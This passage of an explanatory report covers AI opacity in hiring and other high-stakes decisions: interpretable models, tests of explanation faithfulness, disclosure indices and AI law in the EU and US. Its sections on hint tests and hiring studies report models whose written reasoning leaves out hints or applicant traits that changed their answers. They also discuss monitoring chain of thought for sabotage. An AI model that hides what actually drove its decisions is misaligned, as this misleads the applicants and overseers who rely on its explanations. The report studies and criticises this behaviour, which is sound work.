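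In 2026 these methods were more useful for finding a suspected pattern than for explaining a whole decision. Tripathy and Buckmann's study of mortgage decisions, for example, found traces of race inside a model whose decisions showed no racial gap. The researchers knew what to look for and had access to the model's internals, access that an employer using a provider's online service normally lacks. Tracing the CV tool might show that a feature for career breaks lowers scores, but it would probably not fully explain why one applicant got 64. In June 2026, *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* still described both the functions that networks learn and how they learn them as relatively incomprehensible.

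### Models simple enough to read

A provider can avoid most of these difficulties by using a model that people can read, such as a short list of rules, a small decision tree, or a scorecard that adds up points. A scorecard for CVs might start at 30 points and add 4 for each year of relevant experience, up to ten years, and 15 for a professional certificate. An applicant with seven years and no certificate scores 58. With a pass mark of 70, anyone can work out that either the certificate or three more years of experience would have been enough.

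Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) argues that organisations should prefer readable, or "interpretable", models for decisions that seriously affect people. Rudin reasons that an explanation of a complex model must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the model, people could use the explanation instead. An interpretable model needs no separate explanation, and it makes errors in the input, such as a wrong number of past convictions, easier to spot.

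Rudin also disputes the belief that readable models are less accurate. When the data is a table of meaningful items, such as age and income, many different models often predict about equally well, and Rudin expects at least one of them to be simple. The main example is a short list of rules, built from the criminal records behind the COMPAS dispute, that was about as accurate as COMPAS. It predicted a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three.

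Dressel and Farid reached a similar result in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018). A simple formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. The developer of COMPAS has kept its formula secret, so outsiders do not know how complex it is. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against buying a secret formula than against using a complex one.

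Research on pneumonia tests the effect of complexity more directly and partly supports each side. In the 1990s, researchers built models to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. Given one patient who died and one who survived, a neural network rated the first as higher-risk 86% of the time, compared with 77% for a standard simple model. But a readable set of rules learned from the same data included the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. This pattern arose because doctors had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. The team decided not to use the neural network because it might have learned the same dangerous pattern, or others that nobody could see.

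Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) with a newer kind of readable model, which shows the effect of each factor, and of a few pairs of factors, on a separate graph. The model ranked pairs of patients correctly 86% of the time, slightly more often than a complex model built from many decision trees. Doctors could see the false effect of asthma on a graph and remove it. Simple models were less accurate on this problem at first, but better methods for building readable models later closed the gap.

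Rudin's position is harder to defend for images and free text. In a 2012 contest to recognise objects in photographs, a neural network had an error rate of 15%, against 26% for the best rival, and no short list of rules about individual pixels comes close to that accuracy. Rudin's group has built image models that explain a decision by showing similar parts of known pictures, with accuracy near that of ordinary networks. A person can check whether the parts look alike, but a neural network still calculates the similarity.

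CVs are free text, so a scorecard can't use them directly. The provider could have an LLM extract the years of experience and the certificates, then use a scorecard to calculate a score from these facts. The LLM would still be opaque, but an applicant could compare the extracted facts with their CV. However, the scorecard would ignore whatever its designers left out, which might hurt people with unusual careers.

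Rudin suggests that organisations should not use an opaque model for high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well. Applying this rule means building both models and comparing them on the same cases, which a provider that earns money from a secret model has little reason to do. An employer could make the comparison a condition of purchase.

If the readable model is somewhat worse, the employer should also count the mistakes that its clear reasons would help to correct. Suppose the LLM wrongly rejects 50 qualified applicants and the scorecard wrongly rejects 60. If the scorecard's reasons help 10 of those 60 get their rejections reversed, and nobody can successfully challenge the LLM's decisions, each tool leaves 50 qualified applicants wrongly rejected.

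## How explanations and disclosure are tested

Opacity cannot be measured on a single scale, because it depends on who wants to know what about a system. An employer can compare the error rates of two CV-screening tools but has no general way to tell which is more opaque. Researchers therefore measure narrower things, such as whether an explanation matches what the model did, whether it helps the reader, and how much the company behind the model has published.

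### Removing what an explanation names

Methods such as Shapley values rank the details of a case by their effect on the output. An obvious check is to remove the top-ranked details and run the model again:

drop = score of the full application − score without the named details

To test an explanation of a score, testers remove the detail it names as the main reason and compare the drop in the score with the drop after removing other details at random. Suppose an explanation names a professional certificate as the main reason for a score of 64. If the score falls by 15 points, to 49, without the certificate, but by only about 2 points without some other detail, the explanation passes.

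If a test blanks out the job history in a CV, the score might fall because the job history mattered or because the blank makes the CV unlike those in the training data. A model's behaviour on unfamiliar input is hard to predict. Filling the gap with an average value can create impossible combinations, which can also happen when software estimates Shapley values.

A test called Remove and Retrain avoids this problem by training a new model on data without the details named in the explanation. If those details mattered, the new model should be less accurate. But it may recover the same information from other data. If the CV tool relied on career breaks, its replacement could infer them from employment dates and lose little accuracy, so a correct explanation would fail the test. The test also requires access to the model, which people who use explanation methods often lack, as Krishna, Han and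 colleagues (2022) point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*.

Removal can also contradict an explanation that is correct by its own definition. In the earlier example, the change of field had a Shapley value of 0, but removing it from that CV would lower the score by 10 points. The results differ because removal tests only one of the combinations that a Shapley value averages over.

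### Disagreement between explanation methods

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One described a loan refusal in which a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one method and against it according to another.

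The researchers turned such complaints into measures of how much two explanations agree. When two methods explain the same CV score, feature agreement is the share of the top *k* details that both explanations include, and rank agreement is the share that both include in the same position.

| Rank | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Experience | Experience |
| 2 | Career break | Certificate |
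| 3 | Certificate | Degree |

Feature agreement is 2/3, because both lists contain experience and the certificate. Rank agreement is 1/3. An applicant who received only the second list would not learn that the career break mattered.

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Two methods that rate whole regions of a picture agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two that rate single pixels showed almost no agreement, with a correlation of 0.001. In 86% of responses to a follow-up survey, practitioners either settled disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

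*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would spare users from choosing between conflicting explanations, but agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model, because two methods can miss the same thing. Two methods can also disagree and both be right if they measure different things.

### Adding a hint

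Many researchers treat an LLM's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, as an explanation of that answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers that use chain of thought present it as a way to interpret the model. In its sample, 16 of the 42 medical AI papers did so.

To test written reasoning, researchers usually add something to the input instead of removing it. They ask a question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer, and look at the cases where the model switches to that answer:

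faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

An employer could add the sentence "A senior manager recommends this applicant" to 200 CVs that its screening tool rejected, then run the tool again. If 40 now pass and the tool's reasoning cites the recommendation in 10 of those, the disclosure rate is 25%. Some CVs near the cut-off might have passed by chance, and in those cases omitting the recommendation would not be a fault.

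The best-known study of this kind is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice exam questions, including a professor's opinion and an answer key hidden in the question's data. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space does not explain the omissions. In a separate experiment, models rewarded during training for exploiting hints learned to do so but mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

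Young repeated the hint test with 498 questions on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size.

The result depends heavily on how the reasoning is judged. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the main judge. For comparison, Young also ran a keyword search and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

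| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer expected by the grading software | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion has the second-lowest rate by one method and the highest by the other. The keyword search counts any mention of the professor, while the other method uses Claude Sonnet 4 to classify whether the reasoning depended on the hint. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, far above the 39% in the earlier one, but Young used more explicit hints and possibly an updated version of the model, so the two figures are poor evidence that models became more faithful between 2025 and 2026.

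An applicant who receives only a model's final answer may learn much less than an engineer who can also read its full reasoning. By a rough keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, though a short answer has to leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

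### Unstated influences in hiring

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on hiring decisions instead of exam questions, using 1,336 pairs of CVs and job descriptions. Software changed one detail at a time, such as a first name or pronoun, and seven models decided whether to interview the applicant. The researchers called a detail an unstated influence if it significantly changed the interview rate and was cited in the reasoning for at most 30% of the decisions that changed.

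All seven models had at least one unstated preference by sex or race. These preferences favoured women or Black applicants by about 3 to 5 percentage points. A third of the effects across hiring, lending and university admissions had 95% confidence intervals that included zero, so some of the findings are uncertain. The researchers did not count the many other influences that the models cited openly.

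Claude Sonnet 4 was given two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the applicant's debts, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debts. Its reasoning did not mention religion in either case. A loan officer who read only one of the explanations would have had no reason to doubt it.

Asking a model to explain its decision may also change the decision. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,100 CVs from Singapore, with and without a request for an explanation, and found that the request may amplify bias. An employer should therefore repeat its bias tests if it switches explanations on.

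Researchers can also find unfaithful reasoning without changing the input. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. If a model answers yes to both "Is A larger than B?" and "Is B larger than A?", with a different argument each time, the arguments probably did not determine the answers. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely.

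### Objections to the hint tests

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A model's calculation involves a vast number of steps, and any summary in words has to leave most of them out. In their hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the switched answers came with reasoning that did not mention the hint. They then tested this reasoning in other ways, such as replacing it with three dots to see whether the answer changed, or making the model unlearn a single step of it. In some models, more than half of the supposedly unfaithful reasoning passed one of these tests.

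The models also answered each question many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had close to a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. More attempts made little difference when the hint was in the question's data or in a visual pattern, so incompleteness explains only some of the omissions.

The objection matters for research on how models reason, but it does little to help an applicant, who normally gets one explanation. If each attempt independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts would have an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once (1 − 0.87¹⁶), but a single attempt would still have only a 13% chance. An explanation that omits the deciding factor is inadequate for the applicant, whether researchers call it incomplete or unfaithful.

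Another reply is that written reasoning is more informative when a model cannot do the task without it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). A model can use a hint such as "the answer is A" without writing down any reasoning. METR therefore gave three models maths problems too hard for them, with clues that ranged from simple to complex. One complex clue hid the answer in a riddle inside an email exchange.

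METR found only three plausible failures in 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning. It counted a run as a failure if the reasoning neither mentioned the clue nor showed the main steps of working it out. Models did not reliably meet the stricter standard of openly mentioning the clue, even when the clue was complex. METR also used a special prompt to make the models use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often.

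A separate AI model that read the reasoning detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that did not. With that false-positive rate, rare misconduct would still be hard to isolate. If 100 runs in 10,000 used a clue, the detector would correctly flag about 99 and wrongly flag about 376.

METR's results are encouraging about complex behaviour such as planning sabotage, which was its main concern. They are much less reassuring about discrimination in hiring, because a model can react to a name without writing out any reasoning. The unstated preferences that Arcuschin and colleagues found are consistent with this explanation.

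### Whether explanations help people

A faithful explanation can still be useless to the person who reads it. Researchers test usefulness mainly by asking people to predict a system's output on new cases, or by including cases where the system is wrong and counting how often people overrule it. In both kinds of test, a comparison group works without explanations.

Overall accuracy can hide a harmful effect. Suppose the CV tool makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 80 of them right, and recruiters can accept or reverse each one.

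| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 64 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations reversed | 10 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Correct final decisions | 74 of 100 | 78 of 100 |

The explanations improve the final decisions because recruiters accept more of the tool's advice and the advice is usually right. But the recruiters also catch fewer of the tool's mistakes. If those mistakes mostly affect one group, the explanations could make the outcome less fair.

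*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, reports controlled experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The researchers varied whether people could see the model's workings and whether it used two or eight facts about each apartment. People who could see the workings of the simpler model were better at predicting its output. But people who could see either model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This complicates the case for readable models, because a busy recruiter may still miss errors that a readable scorecard makes visible.

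Explanations can also increase misplaced trust. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues gave people help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The help improved their decisions. Adding explanations did not improve them further, but it made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. Krishna and colleagues cite research by Lakkaraju and Bastani, which found that misleading explanations can persuade experts to use racially biased models.

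These experiments mostly predate today's LLMs, whose fluent explanations could be more persuasive. The experiment in which people followed a race-biased AI up to 90% of the time is more recent and more like a hiring decision. It tested recommendations rather than explanations on 528 participants, according to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), so it cannot show whether good explanations would have helped people resist the bias.

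### Scoring companies on disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers of general-purpose AI models make public. A company gets one point for each of 100 items it adequately discloses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has 34 items on the data, computing power and other resources behind a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use and effects. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then contest their scores, which raised the average by almost 10 points.

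The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, the highest result in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Information about the training data, such as its size and languages, was among the scarcest. On average, companies earned 15% of the points for it, and eight of the 13 earned none. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model, so a buyer cannot rule out that a high test score partly reflects memorised answers.

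The fall in 2025 is partly due to changes in the measurement. Only nine items stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made some of the others stricter. The set of companies also changed, and only seven prepared their own reports, down from 14. Some companies did disclose less than before. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped reporting the computing power and energy it used for training. The 17-point drop is therefore a poor estimate of how much transparency declined, but transparency was clearly low in 2025.

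A common objection is that disclosure does not guarantee understanding. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that earlier editions gave points for disclosures that were not useful, such as saying that a language model can do "text generation". In the 2025 edition, companies are instead asked which abilities they specifically trained for. A company can also earn a point by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming the supplier that has it, which is fair to the company but still leaves the public without the information.

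Even a perfect disclosure score would not explain why the CV tool gave an applicant 64. Disclosure is more useful for choosing and monitoring a model than for explaining individual results. Six companies, including Amazon and Meta, did not disclose how they number and retire versions of their models. An employer that uses one of these models may struggle to tell whether its tool has changed since the last test.

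### What the tests leave unmeasured

Removing a detail can show that it affected one score, but not why training made the model respond to it. Hint tests cover only the influences that testers think to insert, so they may miss an unexpected proxy. In user experiments, people may learn to predict the model's output in ordinary cases from an explanation that is false in unusual ones. The transparency index covers companies that develop models, and none of these tests measures how open an employer is about its procedures.

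## What the law requires of AI systems

Most of the tests described so far are voluntary. The law requires some testing, along with records, notices and explanations, but the requirements differ widely from place to place. The European Union has one detailed law on AI, although most of its rules for hiring tools do not apply yet. The United States relies mainly on older laws against discrimination and on a few state laws about AI.

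### Risk levels in the EU AI Act

The AI Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. According to the European Commission, it bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. High-risk uses, which the Commission says include scoring exams, credit scoring and sorting CVs, are legal but subject to strict duties. Systems such as chatbots have lighter duties, mainly to disclose the use of AI. Most other systems, such as spam filters, have no specific duties.

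The risk level depends on the use, so the same LLM can be lightly regulated when it drafts emails and high-risk when it ranks job applicants. A provider can argue that a listed use poses no significant risk, for instance because the software only does a narrow clerical task, but must document its reasons. This exception does not cover systems that profile people, such as a tool that scores job applicants from their CVs.

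The Act places most of the duties on the provider, which it defines as whoever develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the Act also covers companies outside the EU if they sell AI systems there or the output is used there. A software company in Denver that sells the CV tool to an employer in Berlin is therefore a provider.

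An employer can become a provider without meaning to, by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. An employer that instructs a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants would probably be doing the last of these. Castleman and colleagues suspected that many smaller organisations screen CVs with general-purpose LLMs, and those in the EU could face all the provider duties with little ability to meet them.

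### Duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems address risks that include bias, unpredictable behaviour and a lack of transparency, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026. The table links the main duties to the four challenges.

| Challenge | Article | Duty | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability | 9 | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks, and test the system against measures chosen in advance | Provider |
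| Unpredictability | 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness, and perform consistently | Provider |
| Unpredictability | 72 | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance in use | Provider |
| Training-data bias | 10 | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and find and correct harmful biases | Provider |
| Opacity | 13 | Give deployers enough information to interpret the output | Provider |
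| Opacity | 86 | Explain a decision to the person it affects | Deployer |
| Proof of compliance | 12 | Build the system so that it logs events automatically | Provider |
| Proof of compliance | 17 | Run a documented quality management system | Provider |

Article 15 gives no figure for "appropriate" accuracy or robustness. Unless a standard set a minimum, a provider whose hiring tool had an outcome-consistency score of 0.71, as GPT-5.5 did in the Princeton tests, would have to judge whether that was good enough.

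Article 10 requires providers to examine their assumptions about what the data measures, as well as the data's quality. This might have exposed the flaw in the health algorithm that treated medical costs as a sign of medical need. The article does not cover the employer's choice of cut-off, which doubled the gap between men and women in the career-break example.

The amending regulation makes it easier to test for bias when group labels are missing. Providers of high-risk systems could already use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, for this purpose in exceptional cases. The new Article 4a extends the permission to deployers and to other AI systems. The testing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must not be enough for it. The organisation must also restrict access to the sensitive data, delete it afterwards, and not share it with anyone else.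 The ban on sharing could cause difficulty in hiring, because the employer has the applicants' details while the provider has the expertise to analyse the model. Article 4a does not require deployers to test.

The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out a person's right to have the deployer of an AI system explain what role the system played in a decision and what the decision's main elements were. The right applies if the decision significantly affected the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers decisions a manager makes based on the system's output, whereas the GDPR right in the Dun & Bradstreet case covers only fully automated decisions. The article does not specify how much detail the "main elements" must include, so an employer might try to meet the requirement with a short summary.

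Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*. The European Commission's *Article 26* states that employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. They must also inform anyone the system helps to make decisions about, according to the compliance firm Blue Note Logic, and this would include job applicants.

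The maximum fine for breaching the main high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, it is whichever is lower.

### The delay to the high-risk rules

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring. The amending regulation, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed them by sixteen months and gave makers of AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, an extra year.

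| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties, such as disclosing that a user is talking to an AI |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material; the duty to mark AI-generated content, for systems sold before August 2026 |
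| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, including hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The law firm Cobalt warned companies not to overlook the transparency duties, which the delay left largely in place.

The argument for the delay is that companies lacked the means to comply. The European Union explains in the regulation that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment procedures. Keeping the original date would have raised costs, and countries might have interpreted the rules differently. The argument is strong because the law relies on standards to define words such as "appropriate".

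Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that the EU has only gained time. Raposo thinks the underlying problem is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. The regulation simplifies some requirements, such as by shortening technical documentation for smaller companies, but the main duties for a CV tool are almost unchanged. The new dates are fixed even if the standards are not ready. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how to monitor systems in use, which could leave providers of hiring tools only three months to apply it.

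People who want stronger protection have a different reason to object to the delay, which gave providers sixteen more months to bring systems to market under an exemption. The high-risk rules do not apply to a system that was on the market before the start date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Once a provider has lawfully sold one copy before that date, it can keep selling the same type and model. For example, a provider that sold its CV tool to one employer in November 2027 could sell it unchanged to a hundred more in 2028. However, older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030.

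The exemption may give providers a reason to leave a flawed tool unchanged. But providers of LLM-based tools may find it hard to avoid changes, because AI companies regularly retire old models. The original Act treats a significant change as a "substantial modification", which it defines partly by comparison with the provider's initial assessment. An exempt tool may never have had such an assessment, so it is unclear what an authority would compare the new version with.

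The start date of the right to an explanation is also unclear. The postponement covers three sections of the Act's third chapter, while Article 86, which contains the right, is in the ninth. One could therefore argue that the right has applied since August 2026. But it concerns high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them have been postponed.

### Mobley v. Workday

In the United States, an employer that uses AI must obey the same federal discrimination laws as any other. The main ones are Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (which covers race and sex, among other characteristics), the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, and the Americans with Disabilities Act. A lawsuit against Workday, which sells hiring software, is testing how these laws apply to AI providers.

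Derek Mobley sued Workday in a federal court in California in 2023. He alleges that the company's AI-based recommendation system had a disparate impact on applicants because of their race, age and disability (Law and the Workplace, 2025). Workday replied that it was not the applicants' employer. According to the law firm Maynard Nexsen, the court let the claims proceed because the complaint adequately alleged that Workday acted as an agent of the employers that used its software. If this theory succeeds, a provider of hiring software cannot avoid liability just because its customers make the job offers.

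On 16 May 2025 the court gave preliminary permission for applicants over 40, possibly millions of people, to pursue the age claim together. Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action* explains that the court saw a common issue in the alleged use of one system to score, sort, rank or screen them all. Workday can ask the court to reconsider after the two sides exchange evidence.

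In January 2026 Workday argued that the age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, HR Dive reported. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country had already taken that view, but the judge allowed the claims. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the judge let the applicants' claims under California law continue in June, and on 6 July refused Workday permission to appeal immediately.

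As of July 2026, no court had found that Workday discriminated against anyone. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* discusses a March order on Workday's request to dismiss parts of the case. When deciding such a request, the court assumes the claimants' allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim.

A ruling on evidence may matter more for other cases about opaque systems. Law360 reported on 1 June that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data, because the judge found that attorney-client privilege protected it. The data could be among the best evidence of whether the system is biased. A reasonable argument for such protection is that companies might test less thoroughly if opponents could use every bad result against them. But it means applicants must prove a pattern across many employers largely with evidence from outside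 the company.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Federal agencies are now much less likely to help job applicants who claim that AI hiring tools are biased. On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC had earlier supported Mobley, the plaintiff in the Workday suit, and cited its own guidance on AI in hiring, which has since been deleted. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion against the hiring guidelines went further.

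An executive order cannot repeal a law that Congress passed, so applicants can still sue. But a federal agency can demand records from an employer before any lawsuit begins, while a rejected applicant may not even know that software scored them. The retreat therefore leaves much of the enforcement to people with less access to evidence.

Some states have added their own rules. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act, effective 1 January 2026, to forbid employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring. The amended act also bans using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups.

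### Colorado's new law

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in 2024. It was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and the state replaced it in May. The new law dropped the duties to assess a system's impact and to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains.

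The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted in May that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. The law applies when an automated system materially influences an important decision about someone, for example in hiring, lending, housing or health care. The system's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, but the law can apply even if a person makes the final choice.

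The deployer must tell people beforehand that it uses such a system. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe in plain language what the decision was and what role the system played. The person can then ask for the system's name and version, its developer, and the kinds and sources of personal data it used. They can also correct factual errors and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, as far as this is "commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision. They must also look at the relevant evidence and not simply defer to the system.

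Colorado's law also deals with silent updates by requiring developers to notify deployers within a reasonable time of changes likely to affect the system's output or performance. An employer would then know when to repeat its tests. Developers and deployers must both keep records for at least three years, including version numbers where applicable.

The new approach gives applicants more information but does less to prevent bias, which a single applicant cannot detect. The original duty to prevent discrimination fell on the companies that had data on many applicants. Discrimination law still applies, and complying with the new rules is not a defence against a discrimination claim. But only the attorney general can enforce the new rules, and normally has to give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed.

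### Federal pressure on states and AI developers

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler lists the order among the complications for businesses in Colorado. Only Congress or a court can override a state law, so a company that stopped complying because of the order alone would be taking a risk.

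The federal government has become more involved in the release of the most capable models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary scheme that gives the government access to these models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) therefore calls the scheme licensing in practice.

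The scheme does not regulate hiring, but it could disrupt a hiring tool. If the government forced the withdrawal of the model behind the CV tool, the provider would have to switch models during a hiring round, and the scores could change.

### The United Kingdom, South Korea and China

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. Employers there must follow general equality and data protection law, including the safeguards for automated decisions described earlier, and existing regulators enforce it. This avoids the problem of classifying systems by risk, but a provider can sell a CV tool without first showing that it meets AI-specific requirements.

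South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the EU's law. It requires risk management, explanations, human oversight and records for "high-impact" uses, which include hiring. Its penalties are much lighter than the EU's, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000). The government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

China has several narrower laws instead of a single AI act. Since 2021, its Personal Information Protection Law has let people demand an explanation of an automated decision that greatly affects them, and refuse such a decision if it was made by automation alone. Rules for public generative AI services, in force since 2023, require providers to prevent discrimination when they choose training data and design models. The same rules require the output to respect official political values, so they combine protection against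 bias with state control over content.

### The CV tool in Berlin and Denver

The table compares the two main AI laws that would apply if the provider sold the same CV tool to an employer in Berlin and another in Denver.

| | Berlin: EU AI Act | Denver: Colorado law |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 December 2027, for new or significantly changed systems | 1 January 2027 |
| What brings the tool under the law | The provider intends it for screening applicants | Its output materially influences the decision |
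| Preventing bias | The provider must check its data for bias and correct it | No specific duty, but discrimination law applies |
| After a rejection | An explanation on request | A notice within 30 days, then correction and human review on request |
| Enforcement | National authorities in most cases | The state attorney general |

If each employer rejects an applicant from group B in February 2027, the applicant in Denver will get a notice and can ask for a review. The applicant in Berlin cannot yet rely on the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, but the GDPR gives them a right to an explanation if no person was meaningfully involved in the rejection. Under EU equality law, once they show facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none.

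In Berlin in February 2028, the full duties will apply to the tool if its provider first sold it that year or significantly changed its design after 2 December 2027. They will not apply if the provider sold the same design earlier, even if the applicant and the employer's decision are the same.

Neither AI law limits the gap between the tool's selection rates of 30% and 21%. Applicants in both cities would have to use the gap as evidence under general discrimination law, and the employer would then have to justify its selection method.

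### Why compliance is difficult

Similar laws cover different cases. In the earlier example of red and green candidates, the special safeguards in UK data protection law cover the reds but not the greens. The AI Act treats the tool as high-risk for both, because it classifies tools by their purpose. Colorado's law also covers both if the colours influence who gets an interview, though only rejected applicants receive the later notice. An employer that uses the tool in all three places cannot rely on a single answer to whether a person made the decision.

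The boundaries can also exclude a known risk. Colorado's law excludes software that only summarises information for a person to review, unless it also produces something like a score or recommendation that influences the outcome. An employer could therefore avoid the notice duties by switching from scores to summaries, even though Nghiem and colleagues found that summaries can also be biased.

Changing dates make planning harder. Companies that prepared for Colorado's original law worked on impact assessments that the state no longer requires. Companies that delayed preparing for the EU's high-risk rules saved money, at least for a while. The Colorado attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules clarifying the notices and reviews, and the duties begin that day. A company may therefore have to build its process before it knows the details.

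The most persistent difficulty is that the maker of the LLM, the provider of the CV tool and the employer each have only some of the duties and information. The European Union requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information and technical access the provider needs. The amending regulation made breaching this duty punishable by a fine. Free and open-source suppliers are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model.

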